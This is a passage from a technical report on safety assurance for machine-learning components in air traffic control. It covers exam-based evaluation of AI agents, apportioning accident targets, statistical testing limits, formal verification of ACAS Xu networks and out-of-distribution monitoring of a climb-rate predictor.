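The project has also tested an agent on recordings of real traffic. Karp and Iannotta describe a trial in which it controlled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above and commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The partners planned to follow this in 2026 with a "shadow" trial, in which an agent would receive live data but instruct only simulated aircraft. They do not appear to have published any results from it.

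### Why a machine's pass is weaker evidence

Three half-hour exercises provide very little evidence on their own, but they are enough to move a trainee to the next stage because the examiner already knows a lot about how people behave. A person who can keep crossing aircraft apart at 30,000 feet can also do it at 31,000, and someone who sees an aircraft climbing far more slowly than expected will probably look again. Trainees' mistakes are mostly familiar ones, such as forgetting an aircraft when the sector gets busy, so instructors can design exercises that provoke them.

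None of this applies to an agent. It could pass every exercise in Medway and still mishandle the heavy aircraft on the hot day, because no rule covers a slow climb or its training included too few slow climbs. The omitted competencies widen the gap, since an examiner would see a trainee's ordinary good sense in how they respond to a confused pilot or to their own mistake.

The FAA's warning against treating AI as a person applies here. The exam itself is consistent with that warning, because comparing an agent's instructions with a written standard measures what a machine does. An authority would be making a mistake if it then drew the same conclusions from the agent's pass as from a trainee's. Terms such as "digital controller" make that mistake more likely.

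The objection is strongest for learned agents. An instructor can ask a trainee "why did you do that?", and Hawk's developers can look up the rule that produced an instruction. A neural network has no such rule, and an explanation generated afterwards may not describe what caused its choice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to assess another agent on interpretability as well, including the logical coherence of its solutions. So far, the project has tried the exam on agents for which it is least necessary, because engineers can trace Hawk's rules to requirements in the conventional way.

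### One part of a wider safety argument

In the Bluebird researchers' case study, passing the exam qualifies an agent only for a supervised trial in one sector. The network's weights stay fixed, and the agent recommends instructions to a controller who decides whether to give them. A safety officer watches, and the system records every recommendation and response. The safety argument would also have to cover the agent's training, its rewards, the quality of the live data and who has the authority to stop the trial.

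This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the exam is meant to be sufficient, but it leaves open how much a pass should count for. A fail is strong evidence against the agent, since an agent that cannot keep aircraft safely apart in Medway should not be used with live traffic. A pass mainly removes a reason to stop, and evidence about situations outside the exam has to come from the rest of the argument.

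The twin could supply some of it by simulating thousands of hours with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays. But no instructor can watch that many hours, so they would have to be graded automatically, and Pepper and colleagues accept that automatic measures do not fully capture whether a decision was appropriate. The agent would also be tested in the simulator it trained in. If the twin makes slow climbs too rare, the agent will get too little practice with them and the test will seldom reveal this weakness. Even with a perfect simulator, showing that a dangerous failure is rare enough could take an enormous number of hours.

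Examiners could learn more about an agent by designing part of the exam for machines. They could take an exercise that the agent has passed and run it a thousand times with small changes to speeds, winds and arrival times. Instructors would then review only the runs in which the agent's solution changed abruptly. Trainees don't need this test, because people rarely change their whole plan when an aircraft arrives two seconds later. The existing exam is designed for people who have this consistency, and the repeated runs would test whether a neural network has it too.

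### The UK Civil Aviation Authority's position

Bluebird based its exam on training that the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates. The researchers therefore call the curriculum "regulator-certified", but that term describes the course for people. The CAA has not accepted Machine Basic Training as a way to approve software.

The CAA's strategy for regulating AI suggests how it might use the results. CAA (2024) states that it is "unlikely to certify specific AI algorithms or models directly" and will instead oversee the software systems that contain them and what those systems are meant to do. An agent's pass would then be one piece of evidence in a provider's case for a whole system, much as Bluebird's researchers envisage, and not the equivalent of a controller's licence. The CAA also intends to use existing regulation wherever possible and learn from individual projects before reviewing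 its rules more widely, an approach closer to the FAA's than to EASA's. It considers it reasonable that the industry currently focuses on models that stay fixed in service.

The CAA sets a much higher standard in one sentence of its strategy, where it writes that it must be "absolutely certain" that any AI involved in controlling an aircraft will always decide correctly. No exam could show that, and human controllers don't always make the right decisions. The wording is probably loose because it comes from an executive summary, but developers will eventually need a standard they can meet, such as a maximum failure rate or a comparison with human performance.

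They may have to wait, because the strategy set aside 2026 to 2028 for reviewing regulations and preparing new rules. In 2026/27 the CAA is mapping how aviation uses AI and where existing rules overlap or leave gaps. It has published no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives for learned components. Keane and colleagues used EASA's objectives instead, expecting the CAA's guidance to be similar, but they place their agents between Levels 2 and 3, at the edge of what Issue 02 covers. Legal responsibility is also unsettled, and the Law Commission of England and Wales is reviewing who should be liable when autonomous aviation systems, including new kinds of air traffic management, cause harm.

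## Can testing and proof supply enough evidence?

An agent that passes three half-hour exercises has shown some skill, but a safety case also has to show that dangerous failures are rare. The rarer those failures must be, the more testing this takes. ATM has numerical targets for them, but the targets apply to the whole system, so a provider has to work out what share of the permitted failure rate to allocate to a single learned component.

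### From an accident target to one component

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) sets a limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. The limit covers accidents to commercial aircraft in which ATM played a direct part, meaning they would not have happened without some ATM event. It applies to people, procedures and equipment together, so an accident counts toward it whether the ATM event was a controller's slip or a software fault. The figure comes from experience, and *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* tells countries to start from their historical rate of such accidents when they set their own limits.

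The limit must be divided among hazards before it can be applied to any one of them, and EUROCONTROL does not prescribe how. *TLS Apportionment Method* gives example national targets for accidents and for three grades of incident. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a slide deck on joint assessments by several service providers, assumes 100 hazards for each air traffic unit. The last column of this table combines these figures, dividing the targets equally among hazards.

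| Severity | Typical effect | Example national target, per flight hour | Equal share for one of 100 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | Aircraft lose more than half the required separation, and nobody fully controls the situation | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | The same loss, but the controller or crew can recover | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | Higher workload, or a small loss of separation under full control | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

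For the climb predictor, the hazard is that the conflict-detection tool misses a real conflict because the predicted climb is too fast. Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller overlooks one in ten of the conflicts the tool misses, that short-term conflict alert fails to prompt a correction in one in ten of those, and that onboard equipment fails in one in ten of those that still remain. If one in 100 of the remaining pairs of aircraft would then collide, one missed conflict in 100,000 ends in an accident. The tool may therefore miss one conflict in every 100,000 flight hours and stay within 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour. That rate also just fits the share for serious incidents.

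EUROCONTROL's figures imply that flights last about an hour and a half. If the provider gives the climb model two thirds of the allowance and keeps the rest for radar faults, conventional code and procedures, the model's errors can hide a conflict in no more than about one climb in 100,000.

This share is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If controllers who rely on the tool overlook half the missed conflicts instead of a tenth, the model's share falls to one climb in 500,000. *Quantitative Safety Levels* acknowledges that some factors are impossible or impractical to quantify, and a controller's alertness is probably one of them. EUROCONTROL therefore lets providers combine numerical arguments with professional judgement.

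The share of errors that hide a conflict can still show that a model is poor. In the earlier test set, the climb model badly overstated the climb rate in 0.3 percent of cases. It could meet the target only if no more than one in 300 of those errors hid a conflict. That might be true in quiet airspace, but it is much less likely over a busy airport on a hot afternoon, when many heavy aircraft are climbing through other traffic.

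### How many climbs would show it

If a component fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when n ≈ 3/p. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 climbs without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 climbs, and two raise it to about 630,000.

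A centre that handles 1,000 climbs a day would collect 300,000 in ten months, so this target is demanding but achievable. The target for the whole hazard, fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour, is far too strict to demonstrate directly. That would take 30 billion flight hours without an accident caused by the hazard, which is more than 1,500 years of European traffic at the June 2026 level.

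Generalisation bounds often rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average can stray from the true one:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Here p̂ is the failure rate in the test, p is the true rate and t is the margin of error. With 100,000 test samples and 95 percent confidence, t is about 0.4 percentage points. A developer who saw no failures could conclude only that the true rate is below 0.4 percent, a limit roughly 400 times the target. Shrinking the margin to one in 100,000 would take about 18 billion samples.

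Hoeffding's inequality is weak here because it has to hold for any failure rate, including 50 percent, where chance affects the result most. The 3/p rule needs far fewer samples because it uses the fact that the test produced no failures. A loose Hoeffding bound is therefore a reason to use another calculation for rare failures rather than give up on testing.

The same inequality works well for average error. If the conventional code around the climb model keeps every error below 2,000 feet per minute, about 12,000 held-out climbs are enough to measure the average error to within 30 feet per minute, the margin in the earlier example of EASA's objective on generalisation, with 99 percent confidence. A developer could satisfy that objective in two weeks and still know very little about the one climb in 100,000.

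### Why radar tracks are not independent samples

These calculations assume that each trial gives new information, but successive radar updates can add very little. An aircraft that climbs for 20 minutes produces 100 updates at 12-second intervals, all reflecting one weight, one crew and nearly the same air. If the model overestimates the climb at one update, it will almost certainly do so at the next.

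Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group. With a correlation of 0.9, the 100 updates are worth about 1.1 independent samples. A developer who counts 300,000 radar updates as 300,000 trials has the equivalent of roughly 3,300.

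Counting whole climbs solves only part of the problem, because a wrong temperature forecast affects every departure that day. With 1,000 climbs a day, a correlation of just 0.01 between climbs on the same day makes each one worth about an eleventh of an independent climb. The developer then needs 3.3 million climbs, or nine years of traffic at that centre. The formula is approximate for such rare failures, but it gives the right scale.

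Archived flight records can shorten the wait for evidence. A provider with records like Bluebird's could test a new model on years of past climbs in an afternoon, as long as it had kept those climbs out of training. But old records come from older fleets, and they have the usual gaps where controllers stopped climbs to prevent conflicts.

### The case against ultra-high reliability claims

The sceptics' argument predates modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

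Extrapolating the improvement as developers find and fix bugs doesn't make testing practical either. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because nobody can test at such low rates whether the programs fail independently.

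In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability a developer can justify, but not far enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the levels with scientific support "relatively modest". By a simple calculation, a system that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing, if nothing else is known about it.

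How much this limit on testing matters for a learned component depends on the component's share of the safety target. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour ultra-reliable and those from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate. The climb predictor's share is in the moderate range because controllers and safety nets can catch its errors. A tool that separated aircraft by itself would lose most of those defences, and its share would fall into the ultra-reliable range, which testing cannot verify. The sceptics' case is therefore a good reason for EASA's ceiling on assurance levels, but it does not rule out learned components below that ceiling.

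Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time for their example drops to 1.3 years. Testing this quickly is possible only when the right answers are already available. A flow-planning model makes a few forecasts a day and computes each one almost instantly, but testers have to wait for the day's traffic to check a forecast.

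### How conventional software passes

Defenders of learned components reply that this requirement would also exclude conventional software, which no authority approves on the basis of failure statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". But practice varies between industries. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing, though it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

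The reply is partly right. Nobody should require a billion hours of testing for a neural network when a hand-written program can enter service after a few thousand test cases. But a network has no traceable code to back up its test cases, so its developer needs more evidence from testing. Pointing out that conventional software has no failure statistics doesn't provide that evidence.

There is also a case for measuring reliability where possible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Measurement seems worthwhile for climb prediction, because every completed climb shows whether the model's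 prediction was right.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes an "Exceedance Rate", which measures how often a model's error exceeds a safety threshold. The thesis sets one requirement for the whole operating range and another for local regions, so a model cannot pass on good results in common conditions if it does badly elsewhere. It leaves converting this rate into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work, so the link from test results to the targets in the table above is still incomplete.

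### What the MLEAP project found

EASA funded research into whether applicants can meet its hardest learning assurance objectives. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), or MLEAP, reports two years of work by a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Its conclusions are the consortium's and do not bind EASA. The consortium tested methods on three aviation problems: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones.

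The consortium judged methods for checking data to be at a "low degree of maturity", and none of the methods it tried measured completeness directly. To decide whether a data set is complete, an engineer needs to know the full range of situations that can occur, which is often what the data were supposed to show. The consortium advises developers never to rely on a single method, to document why they believe the data are adequate, and to have experts review that reasoning.

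A small experiment with pictures of clothing shows that adding training data can make a model less accurate. The consortium started with 60,000 training images and added slightly rotated and shifted copies. Errors on the unchanged test set fell until the total reached 100,000 images, then rose once the altered copies outnumbered the originals. A developer who fills gaps in the climb data with synthetic hot-weather flights could have the same problem.

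The speech results are more worrying. Airbus trained a model on recordings from French airports and wanted it to get no more than 10 percent of words wrong. The error rate was 11.43 percent on held-out recordings from the same source, but 91.05 percent on a public collection with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents. The accents were only part of the cause, because the recording equipment also differed and many of the airport and airline names were new to the model.

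Larger models with more varied training did better on the public data. After further training on the Airbus recordings, the two best had error rates of about 15 percent on the French data and 29 to 30 percent on the public data. No model got its error rate down to 10 percent on either. A bigger test set from French airports would have measured the first model's 11.43 percent error rate more precisely, but it would not have revealed the model's 91 percent error rate on the public data.

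The consortium also calculated generalisation bounds from the models' structure and training. It used several formulas for each model, and this table gives the range of results. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an error-rate bound above 1 is useless.

| Model | Adjustable weights | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | About 13,000 per network | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
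| Dent detection | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 to about 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Training selects one network from an enormous number of possible ones, and the more there are, the likelier it is that one fits the training data by luck. If there are M possible networks, the margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows to

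$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 13,000 weights of 32 bits each and 13 million training examples, t is about 0.1. With 310 million weights and 20,000 recordings, it is about 400. The consortium estimates that useful bounds for its large models would take more than a billion training examples. A held-out test set avoids the problem, because the developer has already chosen the network before seeing it.

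Even the good bounds for collision avoidance have limited value. They show that the average error over the whole operating range is at most a few percent. But the network scores several possible manoeuvres, and the best two scores can be so close that a tiny error changes which manoeuvre it selects.

In the photograph tests, the consortium had only 11 lightning strikes, and the model found seven. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent. That range is wide, but it excludes the 95 percent that the designers wanted. A test can thus justify rejecting a component with far fewer cases than it would need to justify accepting one.

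To test robustness, the consortium sped up speech recordings in steps of 5 percent. Both transcription models coped fairly well up to the fifth step and then deteriorated, the Airbus model faster. This test is easy to run because a computer can alter the recordings. Altering recordings can't produce a convincing new accent, however, so the developer has to record real speakers. The consortium also found it almost impossible to check how much a large speech model changes when its training data change slightly, because every check requires training the model again.

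### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification can cover inputs that no test has tried. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family designed for drones. Its advice comes from tables with about 600 million entries. To save storage, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables. The system picks a network based on the previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost. That network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five options (doing nothing, or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

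Engineers can verify these networks because their structure is simple. Each internal unit adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear formula. An engineer specifies a range for every input and a condition that the output must meet. A program such as nnenum, which the MLEAP consortium used, then calculates the network's outputs for the entire range, splitting the range wherever a unit might switch. If every piece satisfies the condition, the proof covers every input in the range, including those between test points. Otherwise, the program produces an input that breaks the condition.

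The consortium checked ten properties that researchers commonly use to compare such programs. One requires that a network never give "do nothing" the best score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Nnenum proved seven of the properties for every network they applied to. It found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 for the second property, which requires that "do nothing" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

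A counterexample still needs interpretation. In the consortium's printed example for the second property, the network scores "do nothing" worst and selects a weak left turn. Turning away from a distant, slow aircraft is unnecessary, though hardly dangerous. An engineer, rather than the proof program, has to decide whether to tolerate the turn or retrain the network.

Correct individual answers also do not guarantee a safe flight, because each manoeuvre changes the network's next input. Researchers therefore simulate the network and the aircraft's motion together and calculate every position the aircraft could reach. The consortium describes a case from Bak and Tran (2022) in which the advice jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before two aircraft nearly collided. The likely cause was that the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to +180 degrees when that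 aircraft passes directly behind. An engineer who wrote properties only for single moments could easily miss this problem.

### How far the proofs reach

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because it has five inputs with known limits, each network is small, and the original tables give the correct answer for every entry. For larger networks, EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* reaches the same conclusion as Issue 02, that most proofs hold only locally, around a single input. Newer programs can prove properties of image networks with millions of weights, but these proofs are usually local too.

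The consortium's work on speech shows the difference in scale. It took a single recording containing the words "thank you" and analysed whether any possible disturbance up to a given level of noise would change the transcript. The words stayed the same at every level it could calculate, but it reached the limits of its hardware before finding the level at which they would change. In March 2026, Dalla Corte still saw a significant gap between academic results of this kind and what certification requires.

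The climb predictor is much more like ACAS Xu than like the speech model, since it has perhaps six inputs and would need only a small network. A developer could probably prove useful properties over its entire ODD, for example that the predicted rate never exceeds what the aircraft type can achieve, or that the prediction never changes by more than 20 feet per minute for each degree of temperature.

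Proving the second property would restore part of the chain of evidence that is lost with neural networks. The proof would guarantee that the predictions at ten and twelve degrees above standard temperature differ by no more than 40 feet per minute. Each successful test would then cover a small region around the tested point, provided that real aircraft also respond smoothly to temperature.

But the network's prediction for the heavy aircraft on the hot day would pass both checks. A climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute is possible for that type of aircraft, and the network's output can vary smoothly while being 500 feet per minute too high throughout the region. To catch the error by proof, someone would have to write a rule that gives the true climb rate of such an aircraft in such air without knowing its weight. Nobody can write that rule, so the evidence has to come from recorded climbs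 of heavy aircraft on hot days.

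## Can a monitor recognise inputs unlike the training data?

Recorded climbs of heavy aircraft on hot days are rare, and a provider may want to use its climb predictor before it has collected enough of them. This would be safer if a monitor recognised each flight that differed from the training records, so that the system could switch to another source of climb rates. Engineers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and EASA expects applicants to provide it. Researchers have proposed many methods, but there are good theoretical reasons to doubt that any one method can work for every kind of unfamiliar input.

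### How traffic comes to differ from the records

Traffic can differ from the training records in three ways, and some are much easier to detect than others.

| What has changed | Climb-prediction example | Where a monitor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An input is outside the ODD | An aircraft type that the developer never listed enters service | In that one input |
| Every input is within its limits, but the combination is new | A long-haul flight departs on an exceptionally hot afternoon | In the inputs taken together |
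| The same inputs now lead to a different outcome | Airlines load more fuel for the same destination | Only in how the aircraft climb |

Closed airspace can cause the last of these. When Russia closed its airspace to EU airlines in February 2022, a flight from Helsinki to Tokyo went from under ten hours to about thirteen. If a climb model uses the distance between the two airports as a stand-in for weight, that distance is unchanged, so no check on the model's inputs can reveal that the aircraft now carries many more tonnes of fuel and climbs more slowly.

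In spring 2020, most airline flights in Europe stopped within a few weeks. A flow-planning model would have received traffic counts far below those of any normal spring, which a simple range check can flag. A climb model would have received familiar aircraft types on familiar routes. But many aircraft were lighter because their cabins were half empty, and controllers had less reason to interrupt a climb.

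Jamming satellite navigation drowns out the signals, so the aircraft's reported position disappears or carries a warning of poor quality. Spoofing is harder to notice because it replaces the signals with false ones, and the aircraft may then report a wrong but plausible position. A detector trained on normal traffic might not flag that position, but comparing it with radar would expose the error.

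A program can detect a new aircraft type by looking up its type code in a list. This check can miss modifications that leave the code unchanged, such as the winglets airlines have fitted to existing airliners. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* sorts data into categories by how they relate to the ODD, so that engineers can work out how each category affects the surrounding system. The committee writing ED-324 is building on that approach.

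### What happened to a real climb model in 2020

EUROCONTROL's climb and descent model, a worked example in Issue 02, provides some evidence of how a learned ATM component performs when traffic changes. EASA reports that EUROCONTROL replayed three days from 2020 and compared the model with the existing calculation on a network-level measure.

| Day replayed | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
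|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

Of the three days compared, only the February day came before the traffic collapse. The model kept most of its advantage on the later two, which is encouraging. But three days is a small sample, and the older calculation may have got worse in the same conditions, which could hide a decline in the model's own performance. If the three years of training records included 2020, the model had also already seen traffic like that of the later days. Changed data can reduce performance far more than this, as it did for the speech model in the MLEAP project.

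EUROCONTROL's main test set could not have revealed such a problem. It was a random 5 percent of about 370 million samples, so it contained the same mixture of days as the training data. Holding out the most recent months instead would have shown how the model performs as traffic changes over time.

The model's inputs also limit what a monitor could detect. There are ten, including the airline, the aircraft's type and registration, the day of the year, the coordinates of both airports and the planned climb rate, but not temperature, wind or weight. A monitor that used only these inputs would give the same score to a flight on a normal July day and one on the hottest July day ever recorded. A provider could solve this by giving the monitor a temperature forecast, even though the model doesn't use one.

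When Issue 02 appeared, EUROCONTROL had not yet tested the model on unknown airports and aircraft types. If the model proved unreliable on them, the older calculation would take over. The software that runs the model can also replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. If it replaced an unknown aircraft type with a common one, the network would receive what looked like a familiar flight. A detector placed after the replacement would not flag it, so the detector has to check the original data.

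### How the main detectors compute a score

An OOD detector reduces each input to a number and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors work with classifiers, networks that choose among fixed categories. The network gives each category k a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

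The detector flags the input if the largest share is low. Suppose a version of the climb model chooses between slow, typical and fast climbs and gives them raw scores of 0, 1 and 4. "Fast" gets a share of 0.94, so the detector accepts the flight. The method assumes that unfamiliar flights produce roughly equal scores, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A flight far from the records could get scores twice as large, 0, 2 and 8, which would raise the largest share to 0.997, and the detector would accept that flight too.

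The shares also leave out the overall size of the scores, and would stay the same if every score were 10 higher. A related method, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum in the formula, and this logarithm would rise from 4.07 to 14.07. Neither method suits the climb predictor as it stands, because the predictor outputs a single number and has no categories.

Distance methods do suit it. They measure how far an input is from the training data, using either the inputs themselves or "features", the intermediate values inside the network. The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as an oval cloud with centre μ and measures distance relative to the cloud's width in each direction:

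$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The matrix Σ describes how the values vary together. Suppose long-haul flights in the records usually leave in the cool evening, giving a correlation of −0.6 between distance and temperature. A flight two standard deviations above average in distance and two below in temperature scores 5. If it is two above in both, it scores 20. Neither value is unusual on its own, but if the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, only about one familiar flight in 22,000 scores as high as 20. This method could therefore catch the heavy aircraft on the hot day. It works less well when the data form several separate clusters, because a flight that falls between clusters may be close to the overall centre.

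Density models estimate how common each kind of input is, without assuming that the training data form an oval cloud. One version places a small bump at every training record and adds the bumps up, so an input with few neighbours gets a low density. This is workable with six inputs and millions of climbs, but the results can be misleading when there are many inputs. For example, if 100 independent inputs each follow a bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are exactly average, yet almost no real record is near that point. A faulty sensor feed that reported the average for every input would therefore get the best score.

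Images are harder still because they have so many dimensions. EASA's second study with Daedalean, from 2021, notes that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it, can reduce that number, and poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. According to the study, an unusual compressed version is evidence that the original is unusual, but a normal one proves little because the compression may have removed whatever was strange.

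An ensemble uses the disagreement between its separately trained models as the score. For the five networks described earlier, predictions of 1,900, 2,100, 2,300, 2,500 and 2,600 feet per minute have a standard deviation of about 290, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 150. The method fails if all five networks make the same mistake.

A monitor can also compare predictions with what later happens. Guo and Su (2025) did this for road traffic in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that prediction errors often fall into separate low-error and high-error modes, which change with the driving situation. Their method identifies the current mode and adjusts the detection threshold to it. On large sets of recorded journeys, it consistently detected unfamiliar scenes sooner and with fewer false alarms.

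Climb errors may well have modes too, since even familiar climbs are harder to predict on a stormy afternoon than on a calm morning. Of these methods, only checking outcomes can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. But it cannot warn before the aircraft starts to climb, and results from cars do not show how well it would work for aircraft.

### Why conformal guarantees lapse

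Conformal prediction adds a margin to each prediction and guarantees how often the true value will fall within that margin. The developer takes n climbs that the model did not train on and sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share 1 − α of future climbs, the developer uses the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin. With 999 climbs and an α of 0.05, that is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 320 feet per minute, a prediction of 2,500 becomes a range from 2,180 to 2,820.

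The guarantee holds because, if the next climb comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 950. This argument applies to any network and any pattern of errors.

When the source changes, the places are no longer equally likely and the argument fails. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero, and then longer routes make every aircraft climb 200 feet per minute slower. The same margin now covers only about 77 percent of climbs. The calculation doesn't reveal the drop, because all 999 stored errors date from before the change. If only the mix of flights has changed, the developer can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to stored climbs that resemble the new traffic. That doesn't help if the relation between inputs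 and climb rate has changed.

The guarantee is also an average over all flights. The earlier test set of 40,000 climbs contained 900 long-haul departures in hot weather, or 2.25 percent. The range could exclude the true climb rate on every one of those and still contain it on 95 percent of all climbs.

A developer can use the same ranking to set a detector's threshold, for example by flagging a flight whose distance score would be among the highest 5 percent. This guarantees that the detector will flag no more than 5 percent of familiar flights on average, but not that it will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

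### Five hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose one flight in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar flights but also flags 5 percent of familiar ones. In 10,000 flights, it raises about 500 false alarms and will probably catch the single unfamiliar flight. The chance that a given alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0019$$

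or about one in 526. A centre with 1,000 climbs a day would get 50 false alarms a day and a correct one every ten or eleven days. That is far too many to show to controllers. Even if each alarm only switched the tool to a cautious range of climb rates, 5 percent of flights would lose the benefit of the model.

This detector would do very well on a benchmark. Researchers often report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs with 5 percent false alarms has an AUC of 0.99. The provider could raise the threshold until only one familiar flight in 10,000 triggered an alarm, but the detector would then catch only a third of the unfamiliar flights. To catch 95 percent at that false-alarm rate, it would need an AUC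 of about 0.9999.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when many flights change at once. If new routes or interference made 300 of the day's 1,000 flights unfamiliar, the same detector would correctly flag 285 of them and wrongly flag 35 others. An OOD detector is therefore better at recognising a day with many unusual flights than at picking out a single unusual flight.

A provider could use this by counting each day's alarms, expecting 50 on an ordinary day. Flights on the same day share the same weather, so they are not independent. With the slight correlation of 0.01 assumed earlier for climbs on the same day, a count of 100 could occur by chance on about five days a year, whereas it would be almost impossible if flights were independent. An engineer could still investigate that many days. The count would not identify a single heavy aircraft on an otherwise normal day.

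### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should be judged by how well they reject the model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. They reason that a monitor exists to stop bad predictions, and an unfamiliar input is only an indirect sign that a prediction is bad.

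A network that sorts pictures into ten categories illustrates the difference. It is right 93.7 percent of the time on normal pictures. Accuracy falls to 80.4 percent at twice the normal brightness, 55.2 percent at three times and 37.9 percent at four times. It is unclear at what brightness the pictures become out of distribution.

Even a perfect OOD detector can miss most of a network's errors. Suppose a detector receives 900 normal pictures and 100 at double brightness, and flags exactly those 100. The network classified about 80 of the flagged pictures correctly. The detector catches the errors on the other 20 or so, but misses about 57 errors on normal pictures, roughly three quarters of the total.

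Guérin and colleagues tested six monitoring methods on 54 combinations of data set and network. They found that very good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. They also got better monitors when they excluded pictures the network had misclassified from the monitor's training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also evaluates monitors by how well they detect the network's errors.

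This standard suits climb prediction because radar shows which predictions were dangerously wrong, so a developer can count how many the monitor caught. Errors are also more common than unfamiliar flights. At the earlier error rate of 0.3 percent, the same detection and false-alarm rates give about 17 false alarms for each true one, which is still too many for a controller but thirty times fewer than before.

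Developers can count only the errors they have recorded. If the records contain no climbs by an aircraft with a new engine, a monitor can score well without being tested on such climbs. Familiarity checks are still useful there because they can indicate that the error measurements may not apply. A provider should judge the monitor by the errors it catches where records exist, and treat unfamiliarity as a reason for caution where they don't.

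### What theory rules out

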